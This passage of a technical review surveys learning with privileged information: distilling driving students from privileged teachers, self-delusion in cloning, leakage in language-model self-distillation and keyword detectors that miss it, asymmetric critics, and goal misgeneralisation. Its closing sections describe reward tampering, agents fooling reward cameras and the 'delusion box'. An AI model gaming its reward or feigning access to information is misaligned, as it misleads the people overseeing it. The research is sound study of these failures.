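| Limited teacher, three target points | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

Limiting the teacher raised the student's score on the long routes by half. The gain on the short routes was much smaller, perhaps because the student has fewer chances to go wrong in 150 metres and was already doing well there.

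Limiting the teacher barely changed its own driving score. Both versions scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and they scored 97.0 and 96.8 on Bench2Drive. An engineer choosing between them by driving score would have had no reason to prefer the one that taught much better. However, the limited teacher completed 93% of its routes on Longest6 v2, compared with 100% for the original, so it must have committed fewer or milder infractions to earn the same score.

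The result is harder to interpret because the new teacher not only used less hidden information but also drove more cautiously. A cautious teacher leaves its student more room for error even when teacher and student see the same things. The comparison does not separate these effects. It also does not show whether the original student had learned false cues or only averaged over what it could not see.

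### Steering for the target point

*LEAD* also describes a shortcut. The teacher follows a detailed, lane-by-lane route, while the student receives only a target point, a satellite-navigation coordinate ahead of the car. In the training data the car was always on its route, so steering towards the target point usually matched what the teacher did, even though the teacher was following the lane and the target point merely lay along it.

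The shortcut failed when the point was far away or in an odd place, such as behind the car in a roundabout. The student's planned path then broke into disconnected pieces. The shortcut also failed when the point lay in the next lane, because the student steered hard towards it and ignored the traffic in between. The student also steered hard towards points inside obstacles. These failures occurred in clear weather and light traffic, and they remained after the researchers had improved the teacher, so poor perception and poor demonstrations are unlikely explanations.

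Nguyen and colleagues blame the sparse directions and how late the model received them. A large network first combined candidate directions of travel with the camera and lidar data. A much smaller one, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with 64 hidden units, then adjusted the planned path, starting from the target point. Because the target point entered near the end, the model had little capacity left to relate it to the surrounding traffic. The target point affected the steering but not the speed, so a car that had left its route could turn sharply towards the target without slowing down.

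The researchers removed the GRU and fed in the target point alongside the description of the scene. They then gave the student three target points (previous, current and next) instead of one, so that it could tell a lane change from a bend. Infractions generally fell with each change, but route deviations rose. Steering toward the target point had also brought the car back when it strayed from its route, and the new student corrected itself this way less.

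A larger version of the new student, with more data and better sensors, reached 62 on Longest6 v2, still below the teacher's 73. In Town13, where routes are much longer, the new student's normalised driving score was 14.7 if its training had included that town and 4.0 if it had not. Cues specific to the training towns may explain some of this gap, but so may the ordinary difficulty of driving somewhere new.

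The evidence comes from one rule-based teacher, and the limits placed on it had to be tuned specifically for driving. The researchers did not test the student in a real car.

### Mistaking a guess for the teacher's knowledge

A student can misread its history even if every cue in the simulator is genuine. In recordings of the teacher, past actions are evidence about the hidden state. The teacher drives on past the van only if nobody is behind it, so the probability of a pedestrian after "drove on" is zero. A student trained on these recordings by behaviour cloning learns this association too.

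In deployment, the student has to guess whether to drive on. If it drives on, that action enters the history and looks exactly like one of the teacher's, so the student then acts as if nobody were there, although the chance of a pedestrian is still 57%.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The teacher knows which box has the prize and always opens it. When a model of the teacher's behaviour acts without that knowledge, it chooses a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize.

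The error comes from one factor in Bayes' rule. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, a student that treats the action as the teacher's computes

$$\Pr(s \mid a, o) \propto \Pr(s)\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)\, \Pr(o \mid s, a)$$

whereas the correct belief after its own action is

$$\Pr(s \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto \Pr(s)\, \Pr(o \mid s, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the theory of causation, marks an action that somebody chose without knowing $s$. Such an action carries no information about $s$, so the factor $\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)$ drops out. The student can still learn from what happens after the action.

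Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The teacher is told which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The student is not told, so it starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best. It pulls arm 3 and wins nothing.

If the student treats the pull as the teacher's, arm 3 gets a weight of $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$, and each of the other arms gets $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$. The student's belief in arm 3 then rises to 33%, even though the pull failed. The correct weights are 0.25 for arm 3 and 0.75 for each of the other arms, which would lower the belief to about 8%.

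Every further failure makes this worse. A pull of arm 3 multiplies its odds against any other arm by 6, because the teacher would be six times as likely to pull it if it were the best. The missing reward divides those odds by only 3, so they double with each failure. After five failures in a row, the student gives arm 3 an 89% chance of being the best, when the correct figure is about 0.1%.

Ortega and colleagues ran three games of twenty rounds with each formula. With the mistaken formula, the agent settled on the best arm in one game and on a wrong arm in the other two. With the correct formula, it moved to the best arm in all three.

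### A better teacher can make it worse

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) played this kind of game for 2,000 steps in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, varying how often the teacher erred and how often the feedback was false. Some students that treated their own actions as the teacher's eventually matched the teacher, while others kept repeating their first random choice and so were right in only one game out of five. A small change in either rate could change which of these happened.

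A short calculation shows where the change occurs. Let $p$ be the probability that the teacher pulls the right arm, $q$ the probability that it pulls any particular wrong arm, and $\epsilon$ the probability that the feedback is false. A student that is nearly sure of a wrong arm will on average move back towards the right one only if

$$(p+q)(1-2\epsilon)\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon} \;>\; (p-q)\log\frac{p}{q}$$

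The left side is the average evidence from feedback, and the right side is the false evidence from the student's own actions. With five arms and a teacher that errs 40% of the time, the student can recover if less than about 14% of the feedback is false. If the teacher errs only 10% of the time, the limit falls to about 3%, because a more reliable teacher gives the student stronger reason to trust any action in its history, including actions the student took itself. This agrees with the experiments, in which cloning worked over a wider range of feedback when the teacher made more mistakes.

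These students calculated their beliefs exactly, so the results show what perfect cloning would do. But trained networks have shown similar behaviour. Swamy and colleagues cite driving systems that kept repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration, an effect known as latching. A cloned car that has stopped for no reason may stay stopped, because stopped cars in its training data usually had a reason to wait.

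They also trained networks on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that had to reach a target speed. The teacher knew the target, and the student could observe only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Adding a memory of the last five steps sharply lowered the cloned student's reward, although it should have helped the student work out the target. A student trained with DAgger did not have this sharp drop, and it eventually predicted the teacher's actions better with the memory than without it.

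### When on-policy training cures it

DAgger helps because the student's own guesses enter the training data. Suppose the student pulls arm 3 at random, and the teacher then labels the situation with the action it would take next. The label depends on which arm is best, but the student chose its pull without knowing that. Across many games, the student therefore learns to predict the label from the rewards instead of from its own pulls.

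Ortega and colleagues arrive at the same procedure, which they call counterfactual teaching. More recordings of the teacher would not be enough, because even a dataset with every possible sequence of actions would link each action to what the teacher knew when it acted. DAgger was designed to prevent compounding errors, but this link is a separate reason for on-policy training, and it applies even to a student that predicts the teacher's recorded actions perfectly.

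Swamy and colleagues prove that on-policy training can bring the student's average reward as close to the teacher's as one likes over a long enough episode, under two main conditions. The history must eventually reveal the hidden state, and the student must be able to recover from its early mistakes. If $\epsilon_{\text{on}}$ is the imitation error that remains late in the episode and $H$ is the most that a mistake can cost before the teacher would recover from it, then

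$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{J(\pi_{\text{teacher}}) - J(\pi_{\text{student}})}{T} \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{on}} H$$

Here $J$ is the total reward over $T$ steps. The corresponding bound for behaviour cloning adds up the errors from the whole episode, and in some problems the shortfall is as large as the bound.

Both conditions can fail. If half the feedback in the slot-machine game is false, it contains no information and no method can find the best arm. In the van example, a single early mistake may be fatal, so a guarantee about the long-run average does not help. The proof also assumes that the hidden state stays the same throughout an episode. If somebody moved the prize after every round, a longer history would not reveal its location.

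On-policy training can also remove the delusion without teaching the student anything useful. In an example from *PAST* (2026), the student must write a string of all 0s or all 1s. A student that writes ten random digits succeeds 0.2% of the time. Its teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that digit at every position, so the teacher would always succeed on its own. But the student's earlier digits don't help predict the last one, so the teacher's advice averages out to 50% for 0 and 50% for 1. The student already chooses digits with those probabilities, so training changes nothing.

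Behaviour cloning would solve this problem. A student trained on the teacher's own strings would choose the first digit at random and copy it nine times. Copying is harmless here because every first digit is right, but it is harmful in tasks where the first guess can be wrong.

Self-delusion can affect language models too, because they learn from text whose authors knew things that the text does not state. When a model writes a sentence, it then treats that sentence as context written by an informed author. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps offering cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it twice. They expect the effect to be negligible when the conversation already reveals most of what the author knew, but they did not measure it in a trained language model.

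### Speaking as if the solution were present

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher assesses the student's own tokens, which should protect the student from this delusion. But the student can still pick up the teacher's way of referring to the teacher's prompt. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a trained model that appeals to a "reference solution" when its prompt contains none.

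Researchers call this leakage, and its frequency differs between studies. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, looked for it in models that call software tools. They wanted to train small models on the successes of a stronger model whose reasoning is hidden, as in many commercial models. The privileged information was therefore either the stronger model's successful tool calls, with or without their arguments, or a hint the small model wrote after reading those calls.

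The main method, π-Distill, is also a form of self-distillation, but the teacher makes the attempts. The teacher receives a reward for success, minus a penalty for moving too far from what the student would do. The student learns from the same attempts and their rewards. One setting determines how much of the training goes to each role.

On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, Qwen3-8B succeeded 3.4% of the time before training, 23.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 31.1% after the best version of π-Distill. On travel planning, the corresponding figures were 23.6%, 27.5% and 44.1%.

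To detect leakage, the researchers searched the model's messages for ten words and phrases, including "secret", "hint" and "privileged information". During training, the share of attempts with a match rose for every kind of privileged information and was highest when the teacher saw tool calls without arguments. A penalty on these words reduced the share somewhat and did not noticeably affect performance. When the researchers tested the student without the privileged information, the share did not meaningfully increase over 300 training steps.

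The rise in training is less worrying because the attempts came from the teacher, which had a hint in its prompt and so was not inventing the one it mentioned. The flat line at test time suggests that the model learned to mention the information only when its prompt contained it, even though both roles shared the same weights.

However, a keyword search finds leakage only when the model uses those words. A student could look up a customer by an email address the customer never gave, and the search would miss it. The search can also flag a harmless message that contains the word "secret". The test therefore shows that the student did not mention hidden information more often, but it does not show that the student had stopped acting as if it had such information.

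*Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) found leakage at test time. After OPSD training on math, the student referred to guidance that it did not have, such as a reference solution, answer key or hint, in 3.0% of its answers to training problems and 2.2% of its answers to new ones. With a variant that gave the teacher the structure of a solution, the rates were 0.5% and 0.4%.

These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Penaloza and colleagues. Their students also learned from task rewards, while OPSD uses imitation alone. A list of tool calls is also a different kind of privileged information from a worked solution. Finally, their final experiments included the penalty on telltale words.

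### Leakage that keywords miss

*Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) gives some idea of how much a keyword search can miss. Its detector looks for twelve phrases, such as "the hint says" and "reference answer". For the paper's own method, which produced few matches, a language model also checked every use of the words "hint" and "reference", and found nine more cases in one experiment. Even this second check would miss a student that used a conclusion it hadn't derived without naming a source.

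*Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) defines borrowing in a way that covers this silent kind. A response counts as borrowing if it adopts a necessary intermediate result or final answer from the reference without deriving or checking it. A language model judges each complete response twice, and the researchers review disagreements. But they tested a model that had the solution in its prompt, so the results don't show how often distilled students borrow.

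Zhang also defines leakage broadly, to include any step that the student's text so far does not support, such as heading for a final answer before establishing what it depends on. His remedy relies mainly on a teacher that sees only the first half of the solution, and it reduced leakage under this definition by 21.7%.

There is some evidence that silent leakage in training data does harm. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two sets of reasoning that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for the same 348 problems, one without the answer in its prompt and one with it. Training on the first set raised the model's score from 79.6 to an average of 89.7, while training on the second raised it only to 82.4. The gap appeared in all three training runs.

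The same study measured how often a model states the answer before deriving it. Across eight reasoning models, how much the leaked answer changed this frequency before any training had a correlation of 0.96 with the later loss. Telling the model to derive the result from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end made this behavior less frequent but did not eliminate it.

Some papers use "leakage" for an effect within the training update. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues against letting the privileged solution determine which tokens gain probability. In its method, a program that checks final answers determines whether the tokens of an attempt gain or lose probability, and the solution determines only by how much. *CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and SDPO left models below their untrained scores on four of five benchmarks and attributes this to such leakage. Shorter answers and the loss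 of doubt words could also have contributed.

Updates of this kind may cause the student to memorize particular training solutions. *Leaky Students* (2026) studies attacks that look for this memorization by trying to determine whether a given problem and reference answer were in the training set. Memorization is a privacy concern, but it does not give the student access to the solution of a new problem or the hidden state of a new scene.

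### Probing for the hidden state

Researchers can look for hidden dependencies inside the network with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from the network's internal activations. For a student, there is a limit on what a probe can find. The student computes its activations $m$ from its history, so they cannot contain more information about the hidden state than the history does:

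$$I(s; m) \le I(s; h)$$

A probe could show whether the student keeps track of a fact that its history reveals. It could not distinguish good evidence from a false cue, because both would make the probe accurate in the simulator. For example, if simulated pedestrians hide only behind white vans, a probe could predict pedestrians from a network that registers just the colour of the van.

No published study seems to directly probe a distilled student for the state that only its teacher could see. The closest is *RAIL* (2026), which probes the teacher. In its test, an agent starts in the centre of a grid and has to reach one of four corners, and only the teacher knows which. The method aims to produce teachers that a student can follow, partly by keeping private information out of the teacher's internal representation. A probe on that representation identified the target corner 25.4% of the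 time, where chance is 25%, and recovered the agent's position every time. This is good evidence that the method removed the private information from the representation, but the experiment did not examine what a student learns from an ordinary teacher.

Even a successful probe would not prove that the student uses the encoded information to choose its actions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) makes this point about robot policies that follow spoken or written instructions. The study kept the scene fixed, changed the object named in the instruction (for example, from ketchup to milk), and probed the policies for that object.

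*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests whether a policy's actions depend on its estimate of a hidden state. The researchers find the direction in the activations that corresponds to the hidden state, shift the activations along it, and check whether the policy's action changes as predicted. They compare this with a shift of equal size in a random direction. Their policies learned from rewards, but the same test would work on a distilled student. If a shift towards "pedestrian present" made the car brake and a random shift did not, that would show that the student's braking depends on its own estimate of the hidden state. Researchers would still need to change the scene to find out whether that estimate is based on shadows or on the colour of vans.

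## Critics that see the full state

A student that copies a privileged teacher also copies behaviour that makes sense only with the teacher's knowledge. Asymmetric actor-critic training, in which only the critic receives the hidden state, avoids this because the agent does not imitate a teacher.

1. The actor plays an episode in the simulator, choosing each action $a_t$ from its history $h_t$. The simulator records the state $s_t$ and the reward at every step.
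2. The critic gives each action its score $\delta_t$, the reward for that step plus the change in estimated future reward.
3. The training program makes actions with positive scores more likely and actions with negative scores less likely.
4. It then adjusts the critic to bring its estimates closer to the rewards that followed.

The third step approximates the policy gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the actor's weights $\theta$ raises its expected total reward $J$ fastest:

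$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, g_t\, Q^\pi(h_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction that makes action $a_t$ more likely after history $h_t$. $Q^\pi(h_t, a_t)$ is the expected reward if the actor takes that action and then continues with its current policy. Its exact value is unknown, so the program uses the critic's score $\delta_t$ instead.

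### The tiger problem

In the tiger problem, a standard test of information gathering, a tiger is behind one of two doors. *POMDP Tutorial*, a set of lecture slides, gives the usual rewards: −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other door and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random therefore gives an average reward of −45.

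Kaelbling et al. (1998) worked out the best policy for a version of the problem that restarts each time the agent opens a door. The agent should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. In a single round, this policy takes 2.7 listens on average and finds the right door 97% of the time, for an average reward of about 4. If listening were only 65% accurate, the agent would need to hear the tiger five more times on one side.

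Suppose an agent early in training nearly always opens a random door immediately. Very occasionally it listens once and then opens the door away from the sound, which earns −6.5 on average, not counting the penalty for listening. The table shows how three accurate critics would score the listening action in a single round without discounting.

| Critic's input | Estimate before listening | Estimate after listening | Score for listening |
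|---|---|---|---|
| State only | −45 | −45 | −1 |
| History only | −45 | −6.5 | +37.5 |
| History and state | −45 | +10 if the sound was right, −100 if it was wrong | +54 or −56, on average +37.5 |

Listening does not move the tiger, so the state-only critic gives the same estimate before and after, and the score for listening is just its penalty. Opening a door at random scores higher, at 0 on average, so training makes listening even rarer. Opening the correct door after listening gets a high score, but the listening that made it possible gets no credit. A critic that also receives the history can raise its estimate after the agent listens, because the agent then has information to act on.

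*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) concludes that agents trained with a state-only critic would learn to open a door at random. This is true of the agent in the table, but the result depends on how the agent already behaves. If it already followed the policy of Kaelbling et al., the state-only estimate would be about 4. Opening a door at random would then score −49 and listening would still score −1, so the agent would keep listening as it trained. The state-only critic is therefore most harmful when the agent has not yet learned that listening is useful.

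The error comes from using the critic's next estimate in place of the rewards still to come. If the program waited until the end of the round and used their actual total, a good result after listening would count in favour of listening.

### When a state-only critic is biased

Baisero and Amato show in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that the problem is general. An agent with a memory can act differently in the same state at step 2 and at step 50, so the state alone does not determine its future reward. Without a rule for weighting the steps, the value $V(s)$ is not well defined. A critic can still be trained, but its target keeps shifting.

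$V(s)$ does have a definite meaning if the agent acts only on its current observation and that observation depends only on the current state. Even then, it is generally a biased estimate. Averaged over the states the agent considers possible, it need not equal the true value of the agent's history:

$$V^\pi(h) \ne \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V^\pi(s)\big]$$

Their example has a good state and a bad state, equally likely at the start, and the state never changes. The good state always shows the observation "good", and the bad state shows "good" or "bad" at random. The agent takes the action named by its last observation, and the action "good" gives a reward of 1. After a first observation of "good", the agent is certain to get that reward on this step. But the value of the bad state is an average over both observations, so it includes the reward only half the time. With a discount of 0.9, the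 average of the state values, weighted by how likely each state is after that observation, is 8.33, while the true value is 8.5.

The bias disappears if observations and states also correspond one to one. According to Baisero and Amato, this was effectively true of Pinto and colleagues' block-lifting robot, whose camera had an unobstructed view of the whole workspace. The robot's success was therefore weak evidence that a state-only critic would work when something important is out of sight.

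Their remedy is to give the critic both inputs. The history determines what the agent will do and the state determines how the world will respond, so for any policy

$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V^\pi(h, s)\big]$$

The same holds for $Q^\pi$. The actor chooses its action without knowing the state, so averaging over hidden states gives exactly the policy gradient above. This result assumes the critic's values are accurate, but a trained network only approximates them.

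Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each setting. In the two Heaven-Hell tasks, a corridor forks towards exits worth 1 and −1, and the agent must first visit a priest to find out which is which. Only the critic with both inputs produced agents that solved these tasks. With the state-only critic, agents did well on one of the eight tasks, failed completely on four, settled on a mediocre policy on two and collapsed partway through training on the last. At the fork, the critic with both inputs gave a higher estimate if the agent had visited the priest, while the state-only critic gave the same estimate either way.

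Adding the state also makes the critic's scores vary more. In the tiger table, the history-only critic scores every such listen +37.5, while the critic with both inputs swings between +54 and −56. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that critics with both inputs make the policy gradient noisier, but still recommend them because the noise usually matters less than the bias of a state-only critic, which they show has no upper limit. The noise shrinks as the agent becomes more certain of the state. On most of the popular benchmarks they tried, the choice of critic made little difference, and they note that many of these benchmarks hide little from the agent. This helps explain why researchers could use state-only critics for years without noticing the bias.

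### Why the extra input can speed up learning

Baisero and Amato suggest that the state helps, even though the history already determines $Q^\pi(h, a)$, because it gives the critic a ready-made summary of a history that is hard to interpret. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives a more precise reason, which applies when the agent's memory is imperfect.

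Suppose an agent in the tiger problem remembers only the last sound, which came from the left. If that was the first sound, the tiger is on the left with probability 85%. If it was the second, the probability is 97% if the first also came from the left and 50% if the first came from the right. The agent's memory is the same in all three cases, which is called aliasing, so a critic that receives only the memory has to give all three the same estimate.

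For a critic without the state, Lambrechts and colleagues bound the average error by four terms:

$$\text{error} \le \varepsilon_{\text{learning}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approximation}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{aliasing}}$$

The first term comes from limited training and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of updates, so halving it takes 16 times as many updates. The second comes from the limits of the critic's formula, and the third from a mismatch between the situations where training starts and those it reaches a few steps later. More updates do not reduce the aliasing term, which grows with the distance between the true belief and the belief that the memory supports.

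When the critic receives both memory and state, the aliasing term vanishes. Together they determine the probabilities of everything that happens next, so the critic's estimates at successive steps are consistent with each other. A similar term disappears from the bound on the actor's performance. The theory therefore predicts that a privileged critic helps most when the agent's memory fails to distinguish situations that call for different beliefs.

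The proof assumes a fixed memory and a critic that is a weighted sum of given features, whereas practical agents learn their memory and use deep networks. It also compares upper limits on error, so the actual error may not be smaller. One term can even get worse, because the scores now vary with a state that the actor cannot observe, which may make it harder to fit the actor's update to them.

Cai and colleagues study problems in which observations are informative but do not fully reveal the state, a setting where distillation can fail. Their algorithm learns an approximate belief from the simulator's states, then uses it to weight the privileged critic's values. The algorithm is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy with a polynomial number of samples and a computing time that grows slightly faster than polynomially.

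### Critics that see part of the state

Developers may have only part of the state, such as one additional sensor. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, extend the result of Baisero and Amato to this case. If a signal $i$ depends on the state and the critic also receives the history, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{i \mid h}\big[Q^\pi(h, i, a)\big] = Q^\pi(h, a)$$

so any such signal leaves the policy gradient unbiased. It may still be useless, or make the critic harder to train.

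They tested partial signals on twelve tasks, with 20 runs for each critic. In one, the agent balances a pole on a cart while observing positions but not velocities. These are the average returns after two million steps, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Privileged signal for the critic | Final return |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| Cart's velocity | 0.17 ± 0.11 |
| Pole's angular velocity | 0.58 ± 0.30 |
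| Both velocities | 0.54 ± 0.35 |
| Full state | 0.57 ± 0.26 |

The pole's angular velocity alone was as useful as the full state. In Concentration, a game of finding matching cards, the full state made the agent perform worse. Its average loss was 0.42 with a full-state critic, 0.24 with no privileged signal and 0.13 when the critic received the identity of one recently chosen card. The researchers suggest that the full state contained too many irrelevant details.

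Even a relevant privileged signal did not always help. In Repeat First, the agent must keep naming the suit of the first card it was shown. The final return was 0.35 when the critic received that suit and 0.83 when it received no privileged signal, although results varied widely between runs.

Ebi and colleagues therefore propose two tests for choosing a signal. The first needs only recorded episodes, which can come from a random policy. It removes the part of the signal and of the future reward that the agent's history and action predict, then checks whether the remainders are related. The second trains one critic with the signal and one without, and compares their errors.

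They tried both tests on an artificial problem whose state has five features. The agent observed the first two, but the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. Signals that included the last two did better on both tests. Adding only those two features to the critic's input raised the total return over training by 16% compared with no privileged signal, while adding all three hidden features raised it by 12%. These gains are only about as large as the standard deviation between runs, so it is uncertain which of the two signals is better.

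Partial signals can also add less training time than the full state. In two tasks where the agent had to explore four rooms, training took 58% and 66% longer when the critic received the full state alongside the history than when it received the history alone. Giving the critic a wider view of the agent's surroundings added only 6% and 12% to training time, and led to better results than the full state.

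### Averaging values instead of actions

Imitation averages the teacher's actions over the hidden states, whereas training with a critic averages the values of the agent's own actions. Suppose that braking at the van gives a reward of −1, while driving on gives 0 if the road is clear and −1,000 if a pedestrian is there. If the chance of a pedestrian is 57%, a perfect imitator brakes 57% of the time. A critic with both inputs gives driving on a value of 0 in some training runs and −1,000 in others, for an average of −570. Braking always has a value of −1, so training favours braking every time.

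Suppose the agent can also creep forward, which carries a penalty of 0.1 and reveals whether anyone is there. If it then brakes only when necessary, its average total is −0.67, so creeping forward is the best choice. The critic's values reflect what this agent will do with the observations it actually gets, whereas QMDP's values are based on the assumption that all uncertainty will vanish at the next step.

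A correctly built critic therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged but affects how quickly and reliably training approaches it. A teacher that the student cannot imitate changes the policy that training aims for. Even with a correctly built critic, the agent may not reach the optimal policy, because the critic can only score actions that the agent tries. Creeping forward, for example, earns a good score only once the agent has begun to use the information this reveals. In Poisoned Doors, an agent trained with a perfect critic would still have to find the code by trial and error. Demonstrations can avoid much of that search when the student can imitate the teacher's behaviour.

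Ebi and colleagues point out that the critic can also use a teacher's knowledge. The teacher's recommended action depends on the state, so the critic can receive it as a privileged signal without biasing the actor, even if the actor could never imitate that teacher. They tried this in two card games, and the agent did not end up clearly better in either game than it did with no privileged signal.

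## Which goal the agent learns when reward depends on hidden state

A reward that depends on privileged state determines which policy is best, whereas giving the critic that state leaves the best policy unchanged. Only the policy remains after training, so people have to infer the deployed agent's goal from its behavior.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call behaviour consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well in a given setting, whether or not the network represents that goal. During training, a policy is usually consistent with several goals. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in new conditions keeps the skills that the intended task requires, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained on game levels with a coin at the far end still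 ran to the end after the researchers moved the coin. If it had got stuck against a wall instead, the failure would have been an ordinary loss of skill.

The reward in the coin game was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this failure, goal misgeneralisation, from goal misspecification, in which the stated goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. In its example of misspecification, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at finding correct answers. Computing the reward from the true state helps against misspecification, but its effect on misgeneralisation is less obvious.

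### The most that a hidden reward can teach

Because the agent has only its history $h_t$ to go on, the expected reward for an action is an average over the belief $b_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t, a_t) \mid h_t, a_t\big] = \sum_s b_t(s)\, R(s, a_t)$$

Replacing the true-state reward with this average would leave every policy's expected total reward unchanged. Suppose a robot has to put a block on a target, and its history leaves a 90% chance that it has succeeded. Stopping then earns 0.9 on average. Training cannot make the robot stop only when the block is on the target, so the robot can at best act on the probability that the task is complete.

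That probability depends on how often each situation occurs in the simulator. If nothing ever blocks the simulated camera, a robot can earn the maximum reward while relying on the camera completely.

### A tray below the camera's line of sight

Suppose the target is a sunken tray that hides the block from the camera, so a finished job looks like an empty table. The simulator gives a reward of 1 if the block is in the tray at the end. In one training episode out of 500, a box in front of the camera hides the block, so the table looks empty from the start.

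Two robots push a block into a tray 95% of the time when they have a clear view. One pursues the goal "the block is on the target", and the other pursues "the image looks as if the block is on the target". When a box blocks the view, the first robot feels for the block with its touch sensors and succeeds 80% of the time. The second stops immediately and earns no reward.

| Goal pursued | Clear view | Blocked view | Average in training | Average if half of all views are blocked |
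|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block is on the target | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.9497 | 0.875 |
| Image looks as if it is | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9481 | 0.475 |

The difference in training is 0.0016, so a researcher would need about 150,000 independent episodes per robot to detect it at two standard errors. In deployment with frequent blockages, the difference is 0.4.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which an agent pursuing the wrong goal can lose more than $C$ in reward, and $\beta$ the share in deployment. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$ and training stops once the agent is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward, the resulting agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and lose more than $\beta C$ in deployment. The theorem shows that this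 outcome is possible but does not give its probability.

### What a true-state reward fixes

A reward computed from the camera image would be worse. Suppose the box is always within reach, and the robot can push the block behind it 99% of the time. Hiding the block then earns 0.99 and using the tray earns 0.95, so training favours hiding. With a reward based on the block's true position, hiding earns 0. The robot also has a reason to keep its view clear, because moving an obstructing box aside raises its chance of success from 80% to 95%.

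This is an old concern about agents that maximise a reward based on what they observe. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses the "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. An agent rewarded for its observations would choose to use it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent whose goal concerns the estimated state of the world would avoid the box, because it needs accurate observations for that estimate. The argument is weaker in a deterministic world that the agent has already learned to predict, because the agent no longer needs observations to estimate the state.

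*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that when the agent and the reward share a camera, fooling it also deprives the agent of information it may need. The agent can fool a separate reward camera without harming its own view, so an extra sensor used only for the reward may be a more attractive target than the agent's own camera. A simulator's record of the block's coordinates does not have this weakness, because no object in the scene can obstruct it.

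Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards based on the agent's beliefs, which could work outside a simulator. But these rewards help only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

None of this determines what the robot in the tray example learns. A robot that pursues the image gets less true-state reward only in episodes where the image is misleading. If the simulator contains no box, a perfect reward and a camera-based one favour the same policies.

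### Which cue the agent follows

When two cues predict reward equally well, the reward doesn't determine which one an agent learns to follow. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze with no other objects. "Go to the red thing" and "go to the cross" therefore earned the same reward. They then placed the agents in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

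The agents chose consistently enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually mattered more than colour, a known tendency of the type of image network they used. When agents trained on one object and then on another, they kept some of their preference for the first object's features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

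By the same logic, a robot that first learned to clear tables might still prefer empty-looking tables in the tray task, and the reward would rarely correct that preference. However, the mazes were simple, and nobody has shown that the same rules hold for large models.

Training on more situations where the goals call for different behavior helps. In the coin game, the agent missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many levels had to separate the goals for the agent to learn the intended one in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. When levels were drawn at random, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them. The threshold was also about 10% in the second world, and about 1% in the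 third.

They then let an adversary choose the training levels by regret, the difference between the best achievable reward in a level and the agent's reward. A mouse that ignores cheese outside the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of the original levels distinguished the two goals. The strongest method worked in all three worlds even at 0.001%, the lowest positive share they tested.

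That method relied on privileged information, since a program with access to each level's full layout calculated the best achievable reward. When an estimate from past attempts replaced this calculation, the same adversary's levels did worse than random levels in one of the three worlds.

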